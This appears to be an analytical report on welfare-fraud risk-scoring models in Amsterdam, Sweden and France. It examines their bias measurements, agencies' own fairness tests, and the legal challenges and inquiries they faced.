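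Before introducing a model, Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first model showed the opposite pattern, and the pilot showed the same one.

Supporters of Smart Check could therefore argue that abandoning it would not make the process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, found the city's eventual decision difficult because it meant returning to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people held AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

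The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on the same subjective label and leaves out the number of people affected. A somewhat biased caseworker who flags 7% of applicants may wrongly send fewer women to investigators than a less biased model that flags 20%. The city's first aim, to investigate fewer people, could matter more to applicants than distributing mistakes slightly more evenly.

### What the Participation Council objected to

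Officials presented their plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that everyone on the council was against the plan. They wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt them, and they remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

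In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of the model's features and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 the council's members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They considered it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After six months they withdrew from the process, and the city continued without them.

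When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can mostly flag people who have not committed it. For example, if 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 18 correct flags and about 49 wrong ones.

The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for innocent errors, so more than 3% of applications might be worth checking. In the Algorithm Register, it argued that the model would be more proportionate than the existing process because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. Officials compared Smart Check with caseworkers, whereas the council asked whether so little fraud justified scoring every applicant.

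De Koning thought the whole council would never have supported the plan. He felt its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. This underestimates their case. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union of claimants, worried that officials could hide behind the technology and that mistakes would be harder for people to correct. An applicant could reasonably share these worries without expecting a scandal.

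Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been informally advising the city on its algorithms, objected when he saw the plan in February 2023. He warned in a letter that reweighting by nationality might leave women with a migration background worse off, and that fixing this could leave a problem for those in particular postcodes. Such biases would be hard to detect because each subdivision leaves a smaller sample to test. De Zwart also thought it wrong in principle to use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens would do.

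Amsterdam followed much of the recommended procedure for responsible AI. It consulted academics and the consulting firm Deloitte, obtained approval from its data protection officer and carried out a human rights assessment. But the people it consulted cared most about their advice not to go ahead, and the city rejected it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* is therefore only partly right to conclude that the city followed every piece of advice in the responsible-AI playbook.

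### The decision to stop

Elected councillors had little say in the project. They learned about it only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval. Smart Check prompted the city's audit office to raise the same concern that year. According to *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the audit office found that the city's leaders were not making the difficult decisions about whether to use particular algorithms, although these were political choices. In October 2023 the city executive replied to the audit office that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

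After the pilot, the team was uncomfortable continuing because applicants could suffer consequences. De Koning admitted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

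He also had little evidence of a benefit that could justify the bias. As Weerts explains, a selection method that indirectly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful if it is ineffective. A model that led to more investigations without being better at finding problems would have been hard to defend.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have used the money to hire people for personal contact with residents. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

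In January 2024, soon after the pilot ended, the city repealed the regulation that had created the Participation Council, because an evaluation had found that the council system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Until it had a replacement for the council, the city planned to consult organisations that represented benefit recipients.

### Which objections a better model would have met

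A better model would have resolved the complaint that Smart Check led to too many investigations and found too little. Everyone involved wanted fewer investigations that found more, and the team fell short partly because the training data did not resemble ordinary applications. Training on random checks and setting a suitable threshold might have been enough to fix this. Better labels would also have made the bias tests more trustworthy, whichever measure of bias the city preferred.

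Greater accuracy would have reduced wrong flags for everyone, but the city would still have had to choose whether to equalise false positive shares or false discovery rates. That choice would have mattered less as mistakes became rarer, though in Amsterdam they were still far from rare.

Better procedures would have done more than a better model to address Kroon's worry about correcting errors. Applicants need to know why the city is investigating them and to be able to reach an official who can correct a mistake. Smart Check's explainable scores could have helped, but only if the city had shown applicants the explanations and acted on their replies.

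The council's main objection would have remained. Its members thought the experiment itself affected people's rights, and de Zwart called it "fundamentally a bad idea". Officials could have answered the claim about proportionality by showing that far fewer people faced investigation, and this might have changed some members' minds. But using a more accurate score still means judging one applicant by how others behaved, and those who objected to that would have had no reason to accept it.

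Some critics also disagreed with the city about which problem to solve. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more concerned about the rising cost of living, the duty to report every change in circumstances and the city's distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly picked out might only receive an unnecessary letter offering help.

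## Sweden: an agency's own fairness test disputed by outside auditors

Sweden pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), which runs the scheme, cannot easily find out whether a child was ill. Parents declare the illness on their honour, and Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), a memo on wrong payments, describes checks as missing or incomplete because full checks would be too expensive or impossible. From 2013 the agency used machine learning to pick out risky applications. After its own inspectorate found that the model did not treat people equally, the agency wrote a fairness test that the model would have passed. Amsterdam, by contrast, gave up its model after finding bias in a live pilot.

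### How a score led to an investigation

The model gave each application a risk score. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*, the highest-scoring applications went to the agency's control department, which handles cases of suspected criminal intent. Those with lower scores went to ordinary caseworkers, who investigated without presuming intent. Control investigators could search a parent's social media, obtain records from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

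The agency said that a flag did not automatically lead to an investigation and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it. But Försäkringskassan (2025), a report on the agency's use of AI, explains that the agency checked some applications for this benefit before paying. An investigation could therefore delay payment, and Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes parents who could not afford basic essentials and did not know that an algorithm had flagged them.

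As in Rotterdam, a high score was weak evidence of dishonesty. The agency refused to disclose the model's code or features, so outsiders cannot check whether the model could tell honest mistakes from fraud.

### Where the auditors found their data

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their audit in November 2024. Lighthouse had been sending the agency freedom-of-information requests since October 2021, and the agency had rejected nearly all of them. As a test, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it said those were confidential too. The agency argued that disclosure would help people evade detection, and it says an appeal court in Stockholm upheld that position.

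The Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which supervises the agency, had examined the model in 2018. It gave the reporters its report's dataset, which the agency had refused to release. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the data cover 6,129 people whose applications the agency investigated in 2017, and show whether the investigation found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

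The inspectorate supplied separate tables by sex, country of birth, foreign background, income and education. A person has a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad. Nobody can link the tables, so they can't be used to study combinations such as women with a foreign background. Unlike in Rotterdam, where the reporters had the model but no outcomes, in Sweden they had only outcomes, so they could measure disparities but not trace them to particular features.

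### What the random cases added

With only the flagged cases, an auditor could have seen who was flagged and how often the flags were right. The auditor would have reported that flags were right slightly less often for women than for men, and might not have investigated further.

The random sample also let Lighthouse Reports estimate who applies for the benefit and how often each group makes mistakes. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, so Lighthouse Reports estimated that 429,614 of the 977,730 people who applied in 2017 were men. It multiplied this number by the share of men in the sample who had made a mistake to estimate how many men were at fault overall. It then subtracted the men correctly flagged by the model to estimate how many the model had missed. The other male applicants had made no mistakes, and the auditors used their number to calculate the false positive rate.

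A sample of 1,047 is still fairly small. If about a fifth of applicants make a mistake, the difference between women's and men's mistake rates has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The sample could therefore miss a small difference, but probably not one large enough to match the gap in flagging, such as 24% of women and 16% of men making mistakes.

Random selection also does not improve the checks themselves. If caseworkers cannot tell that a child was well, or if they look harder at some parents than others, the random cases will contain the same errors.

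### Who was flagged

The auditors found large disparities on most measures. The table gives the first group's rate divided by the second's, so 2 means twice as high.

| Groups compared | Share flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.31 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
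| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

In the last three rows, the apparent direction of the bias depends on the measure, as it did in Amsterdam. Among people who had done nothing wrong, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background, but flags against people with a foreign background were more often correct.

Women fared worse on both measures, even though the random cases showed that they made no more mistakes than men. The impossibility results depend on unequal base rates, so they cannot explain this disparity. Women who had made a mistake were also about 1.4 times as likely to be caught as men who had (1.5 × 0.93). The model flagged women who had made no mistakes and missed mistakes by men, which suggests poor prediction more than a difficult choice between kinds of fairness.

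Low earners were flagged 2.97 times as often as high earners, but the flags against them were more often right, so they received less than 2.97 times as many wrong flags per head. Their false positive rate, the share of faultless people who were flagged, can be more than three times as high only if a smaller share of low earners were faultless. This difference in base rates may explain some of the extra flagging.

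Lighthouse Reports also compared each group's share of the people flagged with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. Women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree were all over-represented among those flagged. When the inspectorate used a similar measure in 2018, the agency replied that it was unclear whether such tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The objection has some merit, because the model flagged only about 0.5% of applicants, and the people at the top of a ranking do not necessarily resemble everyone who makes a mistake. But it does not explain the gap in false positive rates.

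The model flagged only roughly 0.6% of women and 0.4% of men. The gap is large as a ratio but well within the two-percentage-point tolerance mentioned in the first section. If a fifth of applicants, or nearly 200,000 people, made mistakes, the model's 5,082 flags could have selected at most 2.6% of them for investigation.

### The agency's fairness test

After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed its own procedure for checking equal treatment, and Lighthouse Reports obtained a document describing it. Officials first compare a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. The group fails if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. If the group passes, officials do no further checks on it.

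If it fails, officials compare the group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes the model found. A difference of up to 10 percentage points is acceptable. If the difference is larger, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The auditors applied both comparisons to the 2017 data. People with a higher education were the only group to fail the first, because their share had halved, but they passed the second, so the model needed no changes by the agency's standard.

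The limits are very loose. If two groups each made up half of all applicants, one could account for just under 75% of the people selected, and the other just over 25%, without the model failing the test. The model could therefore flag one group at almost three times the rate of the other. The auditors calculated that the agency's limits would allow the model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

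The second comparison can also hide a large difference in precision. Suppose the model flags 750 people in group A, 40% of them correctly, and 250 in group B, 60% of them correctly. It finds 300 mistakes in group A and 150 in group B. Group A then has 75% of the flags and 67% of the mistakes found, a difference of eight points, so the model passes even though 60% of its flags in group A are wrong, compared with 40% in group B. Comparing precision directly between the groups would have made this obvious. The auditors criticised the agency for not doing so, and for not testing combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background.

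The procedure uses the agency's best evidence, the random sample, only to find out who applies. It ignores how many mistakes each group in the sample made, so a group can be heavily over-represented and still pass without anyone checking whether its members make more mistakes.

Lighthouse Reports called the procedure self-serving. The agency had written a test lenient enough to pass a model that its inspectorate had criticised, and it applied the test itself. This does not prove that officials chose the limits to protect the model, since any limit involves a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable. But the agency refused to disclose the results, so nobody outside could challenge that judgement in a particular case.

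### Whether an investigation is a disadvantage

The agency did not dispute the auditors' figures. Anders Viseth, its head of analytics, said the agency did not consider selection a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. He added that the models were among its most accurate and that it had to use its resources cost-effectively.

Viseth's argument matters legally because indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage. But investigations delayed payments and could involve questioning a parent's neighbours, and the SyRI court had objected to much less serious effects.

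In *Self‐screening Effects of Monitoring*, Häkkinen Skans and Johansson (2018) studied the agency's random checks on applications for this same benefit. They found that parents whose applications the agency checked were less likely to apply again in the near future. Some may have stopped claiming for healthy children, while others may have been put off claiming money they were entitled to.

Human decisions don't guarantee equal treatment either. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, uses information from the agency to show that caseworkers tended to assume people with foreign-sounding names did not speak good Swedish. Caseworkers wrote to them instead of phoning, which could make their cases take longer.

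When reporters asked why the agency had an equal-treatment procedure if selection was harmless, it said only that it had considered one "appropriate".

### How wrong days became estimated fraud

The agency often cited the scale of fraud to justify its secrecy. It estimated that it wrongly paid out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in this benefit, and that parents obtained SEK 800 million (€69 million) of that by cheating.

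These estimates came from a random sample of applications. Caseworkers identified the days the agency had wrongly paid for, and found at least one in 20.2% of applications. They did not investigate whether the parents had meant to cheat. The agency counted an application as fraud if it contained two or more wrongly paid days.

Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications count as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that with a cutoff of four days instead of two, the share would fall to just over 6%. In a sample of 1,000 applications, about 202 would contain a mistake. Around 50 of these would count as fraud at two days but only about 12 at four, even though the parents' behaviour is the same in both cases. The agency refused to explain its choice of cutoff, saying this would help people who wanted to commit fraud.

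The number of wrong days is a poor proxy for intent. The rule can classify a parent who mistakenly enters the wrong week for a three-day absence as dishonest, while treating a parent who lies about a single day as honest. Caseworkers may also miss some fraud when they cannot tell whether a child was ill. The random sample therefore gives reasonable evidence of how much the agency overpaid, but not of how much of that was fraud.

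The auditors also looked at what happened to people the agency suspected. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 of them (about 31%) to the police. The following year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, about 24% of which ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). These figures cast doubt on how often the agency's suspicions were right, but they cannot replace its estimate, because some parents who cheated will have escaped conviction.

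### The warnings and the model's withdrawal

Swedish bodies had criticised the agency's use of profiling for years. In 2016 a government-appointed Integrity Committee called it "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity. The inspectorate reported in 2018 that the model "in its current design" did not meet the standard of equal treatment, but the agency rejected the inspectorate's analysis. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people and was breaking the GDPR. Isabell Mixter, a Left Party member of parliament, recalled this warning in *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), in which she asked the responsible minister, Anna Tenje, whether she would act.

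In May 2025 the agency still described risk profiles as an effective way to prevent benefit crime. In its report on AI, it acknowledged that biased data could lead to discrimination and that this could be hard to foresee, but it also saw great potential for AI in detecting fraud.

The following month Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry, citing the article by Lighthouse Reports. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked what personal data the agency used, whose data they were, and whether the agency had assessed the effects on privacy. IMY could have issued a reprimand, ordered changes or imposed a fine. It was examining only whether the agency complied with data protection law.

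The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), which announced the closure, made no finding on whether the model had been lawful.

No authority had ordered the agency to stop using the model. The agency told the trade magazine Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for AI systems that public authorities use to decide access to benefits. The timing suggests the inquiry also played a part, but the agency did not give this as a reason.

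Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency had less need of the model anyway, because it now received absence data from employers and expected the data to be fairly accurate. A record that a parent was at work on a day they claimed for is much more direct evidence of a mistake than a risk score. But the absence data cannot show whether a child was ill, and it is only as reliable as the employer's record-keeping.

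### The position in 2026

No Swedish authority had ruled on whether the model was discriminatory. The inspectorate had evaluated equal treatment but not decided a discrimination case. The national audit office did not examine individual cases or try to measure how common discrimination was. Its 2026 report covered only ethnicity, not the disparity between women and men.

The Equality Ombudsman, which enforces Sweden's discrimination law, can examine the Social Insurance Agency's decisions. But its supervision depends on individual complaints, and no complaint about ethnic discrimination in official decisions had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies in the audit. Parents are especially unlikely to complain when they do not know that an algorithm selected them. Riksrevisionen recommended that the ombudsman consider opening cases on its own initiative, even without an individual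 victim, and that agencies regularly check their decisions for risks of ethnic discrimination. Several agencies were unsure how to carry out such checks without breaking data protection rules.

The inspectorate had also returned to the subject in a broader review of automation and AI in social insurance. The review made no recommendations to the agency, which replied that it had no comments (Försäkringskassan (2026)).

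In August 2026 the government accepted that agencies were doing too little to prevent discrimination. Regeringen's *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026), its formal reply to the audit, assigned the ombudsman to help agencies find and manage the risks, including those from AI. The ombudsman must report back by March 2028. Agencies take part in this kind of work voluntarily, and it cannot lead to a binding decision against them.

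## France: a published model that targets low-income households by construction

Sweden's agency withdrew its model without disclosing the code. France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), began using a new model in January 2026 and published its code the same month, so outsiders can see which facts raise a household's score. Cnaf accepts that the model tends to pick out low-income households, and has told France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, that this follows from where overpayments occur. The 25 organisations opposing Cnaf in the case call this discrimination.

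### How a household reaches an inspector's list

The fund's 101 local offices pay family, housing, disability and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households every month. The amounts often depend on what people declare about their income, family and home. Each household also gets a monthly risk score between 0 and 1. According to Cnaf's press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the model is used to identify households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. A high score predicts that a household will owe money, regardless of whether it lied or misread a form.

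Local offices give their inspectors lists of high-scoring files, ranked from highest to lowest. An inspector decides whether to open a check, and may ask for documents or visit the home. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) adds that the offices choose other files at random or because their data conflict with another agency's.

The fund stresses that the model accounts for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks a year, but nearly all of those checks are automatic comparisons of data. The model prompted about 160,000 of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out in 2024, or 6.5%. That is a little over 1% of households, compared with almost 2% in 2021.

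When the fund replaced its 2018 model, it excluded nationality, sex, address, earlier checks and disputes, and data on behaviour, such as how often people logged in to their accounts. The new model has two parts because the government began pre-filling the income declarations for two benefits in March 2025. One part scores the months before that change and the other scores the months after it. The fund weights each part by its share of the past two years, so the two counted equally in March 2026 and the older part will drop out in March 2027.

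### Combining the published odds ratios

Both parts use logistic regression, a standard statistical method that works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each feature of a household multiplies its odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, a ratio above 1 raises the score and a ratio below 1 lowers it:

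odds = starting odds × ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × …

score = odds / (1 + odds)

A hypothetical parent works on short contracts at around the minimum wage. The household receives about €700 a month in benefits, including more than €250 from the *prime d'activité*, which tops up low wages. Its entitlement to the RSA, the minimum-income benefit, has changed twice in the past two years. The ratios below come from the fund's published note, as quoted in *Mémoire en observations*, a January 2026 brief by the claimants' lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh.

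| Feature | Part for months before pre-filling | Part for months after |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of €200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All three together | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| For comparison: income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a household with none of these features scores 0.05, which means odds of about 0.053. In the newer part of the model, the three features multiply the odds by 8.4, to about 0.44, which gives a score of 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31. The older part gives a score of about 0.22. A household with an income of twice the minimum wage and none of the other features would score between 0.02 and 0.03. The parent's score is high because the household depends on several payments and its circumstances keep changing, although nothing in the file suggests a false declaration.

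In *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table of the old model's weights, Cnaf describes odds ratios as risk multipliers, which is accurate only when the risk is small. Here the odds rise by a factor of 8.4, but the score rises by a factor of only about six.

The model also multiplies a household's risk by 2.9 if the household corrects the government's pre-filled income figure downwards by €150 in at least two quarterly declarations. The fund told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. It also conceded that the pre-filled data sometimes contain errors, mostly because information arrives late, so the model will rate some people as riskier for correcting a real mistake.

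### The fund's study of its own scores

In October 2025 the fund's statistics department compared households scoring in the top 5% with everyone who received benefits in 2024. It gave the results to the ethics committee that the fund had set up that year. Some of the organisations suing the fund sit on the committee, and they submitted the study to the court. *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 brief by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, quotes the figures below, which concern the 2018 model.

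| Group | Share of all households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by the model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives the in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Head of household unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |

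The brief also gives separate figures for people from outside the European Union, but these may not be directly comparable with its other figures. It puts couples with two foreign partners at 4% of households and couples with two non-EU partners at 6.8%. The second group is part of the first, so the two figures can't be shares of the same total. The 6.8% is probably a share of couples only.

According to the claimants, the new model over-represents almost all the same groups as the old one. In October 2025, the fund confirmed to its ethics committee that the two models differ little for most of the groups studied, and suggested that this is because the benefits system itself has changed little since 2018 (Cnaf, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes*, 2025).

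Removing a sensitive feature can achieve little, as the case of single parents shows. The 2018 model used family status directly, with an odds ratio of 1.7 for single parents relative to couples with children. In the data behind that model, 18.7% of single parents had an overpayment of the kind it was meant to detect, compared with 6.6% of couples with children. Those rates imply a raw odds ratio of about 3.3, so much of the difference already came from other features that single parents tend to share, such as the benefits they receive. The fund then dropped family status, but a working group of the committee heard that single parents still made up 43% of the top 5% under the first part of the new model and 40% under the second, compared with 43% under the old model, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025).

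The claimants regard the study as proof because the fund's own statisticians produced it and it covers every household, which rules out sampling error. The fund told the court in January 2026 that the study was neither reliable nor significant. In the study, the groups' shares of actual checks under the old model were at least as high as their shares of scores in the top 5%. This answers, for that model, the possible objection that a top score does not necessarily lead to a check. The objection is stronger for the new model, which had not yet prompted any checks. The working group thought it unsafe to assume that inspectors would use the new scores as they had used the old ones.

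The study shows who gets high scores. A more serious gap is that the figures in the brief do not include how often checks on each group found an overpayment. An auditor would need those results to compare precision or false positive rates across groups, as Lighthouse Reports did for Sweden.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, filed case no. 498440 in October 2024. In their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, they ask the court to overturn the fund's refusal to stop scoring households. La Quadrature du Net announced in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that ten more organisations had joined the case.

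The fund replaced the model while the case was under way, so the claimants added a fallback request in January 2026. They argued that the new model is also discriminatory and that the court should end the scoring from that month even if it finds the original refusal lawful. At that point they had never seen the weights of the 2018 model. The fund had refused to release them, arguing that disclosure would help people commit fraud, and it still defended keeping them secret in a brief it filed five days after publishing the new code.

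The claimants expected a hearing in the spring of 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have decided the case by early December. La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice so that the answer applies across Europe.

### Indirect and direct discrimination

The claim of indirect discrimination rests mainly on the study. The legal test is the same European one that applied to the Dutch student grants. The protected grounds in French law include sex, origin, family situation, disability and, importantly here, vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation.

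Once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify itself. The fund argued that this rule applies only when identified victims bring the case. The claimants cite rulings of the EU's Court of Justice in which associations relied on the rule without representing a particular victim. The fund's position is also hard to reconcile with the November minutes, in which its own working group noted that the fund bore the burden of proof.

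The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, gave the court an opinion in October 2025. It accepted that managing public money well and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but concluded that the fund had not supplied enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve them. The Défenseur found that the fund had failed to rule out indirect discrimination, which the fund could still try to do with better evidence. La Quadrature du Net goes too far when it says the opinion confirms serious discrimination.

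The fund responds that the targeting "tends, by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it picks fewer households with no income at all. It adds that any other method, such as choosing files at random or by the size of the payments, would put different pressure on some groups. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh treats the first remark as an admission that the fund aims at the poor. The remark reads more naturally as a description of the effect, but indirect discrimination does not require a hostile aim. The second remark is true, but it is hardly an objection for the claimants, who want more of the checks to fall on other households. Single parents would make up about 16% of random checks instead of 49%.

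The direct discrimination claim is more ambitious. The claimants argue that a protected characteristic only has to raise the score for the discrimination to be direct, as receiving the in-work benefit does. The fund replies that it cannot calculate anyone's benefits without these facts. The claimants answer that using income to calculate payments is different from using it to choose whom to investigate. They have a point, because a fact the fund needs for one purpose is not automatically fair to use for another.

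But if the court accepts the claimants' reading, it will be hard for any agency in France to score people on means-tested benefits, however carefully it chooses the model's features. The working group called it inevitable that the features reflect a household's economic situation, since many benefits depend on income, including the ones with the most overpayments. The only alternative it saw was random selection, which would mean giving up targeting.

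The claimants also allege direct sex discrimination, arguing that the older models raised the scores of single-parent households and that about 95% of the single parents who receive benefits from the fund are women. This looks harder to establish, because EU law treats a criterion as directly discriminatory if it is inseparable from a protected characteristic, and some single parents are men. The 2018 model's table contains more direct evidence, because it has separate categories for men and women living alone. Women had a slightly higher odds ratio (1.2 compared with 1.1), even though a smaller share of them had been overpaid (10.5% compared with 12.0%). The new model no longer separates men and women.

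### Whether the intrusion is proportionate

The claimants argue that the fund processes a great deal of intimate data for a modest purpose. The fund defends the model as a tool for fighting fraud, which French constitutional law recognises as an important aim. The claimants reply that a model trained to find overpayments cannot detect an intention to cheat, and the training label supports this claim. They conclude that the court should weigh the intrusion against the recovery of overpayments alone.

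Critics also questioned whether earlier models should have included some of their features. One version counted the emails a household had sent and the days on which it had used the fund's website. These features may have correlated with overpayments, but a claimant could reasonably ask why contacting the office should lead to a check. The fund met this objection by removing them, without giving up targeting, so this part of the dispute required only the correction of a badly specified model.

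The fund says its targeting is efficient. In tests between April and July 2025, a higher share of the files selected by the new model contained overpayments than of those selected by the old one, and the overpayments were larger on average. The claimants dispute that the scoring works better than other ways of choosing files, and argue that efficiency alone could not justify it. They suggest that staff could instead identify specific patterns of serious fraud, using criteria that do not disadvantage protected groups. It is uncertain whether such criteria exist, since patterns defined by staff can disadvantage these groups as much as statistical ones. In the Dutch student grant checks, most of the disparity in home visits arose when staff chose the cases by hand.

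### Is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The fund says that its computer only calculates a score and that an inspector decides whether to open a check, a defence that might have been enough until recently.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. It held that "decision" has a broad meaning and can include calculating a score that estimates whether someone will repay a loan. The claimants argue that the fund's calculation is also a decision, that no human takes part in it, and that a high score significantly affects the household because it leads to a check.

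The last step depends on how closely inspectors follow the scores. The fund submitted figures to the court on the share of households its offices checked within 12 months of scoring them.

| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9–1 | 63% |

The fund points out that 37% of even the highest-scoring households were not checked, and argues that the score therefore cannot be what decides who is checked. The claimants reply that the chance of a check rises steadily with the score. They add that the table understates the connection because it combines offices with different cutoffs and does not separate the types of check. According to the November minutes, the working group thought the 37% suggested that decisions were not automatic, but it also noted that inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%, because these come first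 on their lists. The rules on repeat checks may explain part of the apparent conflict. Offices normally had to wait 12 or 18 months before checking a household again, so some high scorers may have been temporarily exempt.

Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also argues that if scores have little influence on who is checked, the fund does not need to process so much personal data, and if they have a strong influence, Article 22 applies. The argument is not conclusive, because a score could be useful to an inspector without determining the outcome. The working group saw a real risk that a court would find the scores decisive, and recommended drawing attention to the inspectors' training.

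The two sides also disagree about how burdensome a check is. The fund said that a check merely requires people to answer an inspector's requests. The claimants described inspectors who question neighbours and count toothbrushes, and the Défenseur des droits considered checks intrusive and potentially stigmatising. Vincent Dubois, a sociologist who studied the checks for the fund, found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when the model had selected a case. One employee described feeling that there must be something to find. Britain's DWP tries to prevent this by mixing in random cases.

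Even if the scores count as decisions, they may still be lawful, because French law allows public bodies to make some automated decisions. The claimants argue that this exception covers only formal administrative decisions, which have a named author and which the agency sends to the person concerned. A score has neither. They are therefore arguing that a score is a decision under EU law but not a formal administrative decision under French law. These positions can both hold because EU law defines "decision" independently. If the claimants win on this point, removing biased features will not be enough to make the scoring lawful.

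### Why complicated benefits produce more errors

The fund told its ethics committee that the risk of overpayment depends less on who people are than on the rules of the benefits they receive. The in-work benefit carries a higher risk than the RSA. People furthest from employment often receive the RSA with no other income, so they have little to declare and few chances to make a mistake, while people whose wages vary have to report new figures every quarter. When one partner in a couple is recorded as not working, the information about that partner is often wrong or out of date, which also raises the score.

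Equally careful people can have very different error rates. Suppose everyone has a 2% chance of getting any one income figure wrong. A household whose income never changes has to get one figure right, so its risk is 2%. A household whose income changes every month has to get 12 figures right in a year, so its chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. A model that gives the second household a higher score correctly predicts which is more likely to make a mistake, even though the two are equally honest and careful.

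The fund's figures suggest that better prediction could reduce the disparity in checks between single parents and other households, but not eliminate it. The fund estimates that 31% of single parents have a lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Single parents account for 16% of households and 27% of these overpayments, but they received 49% of the checks prompted by the model in 2024. This made them about five times as likely to face such a check as other households. If the fund could identify every overpayment perfectly and checked a random selection of them, single parents would still be about twice as likely to face a check.

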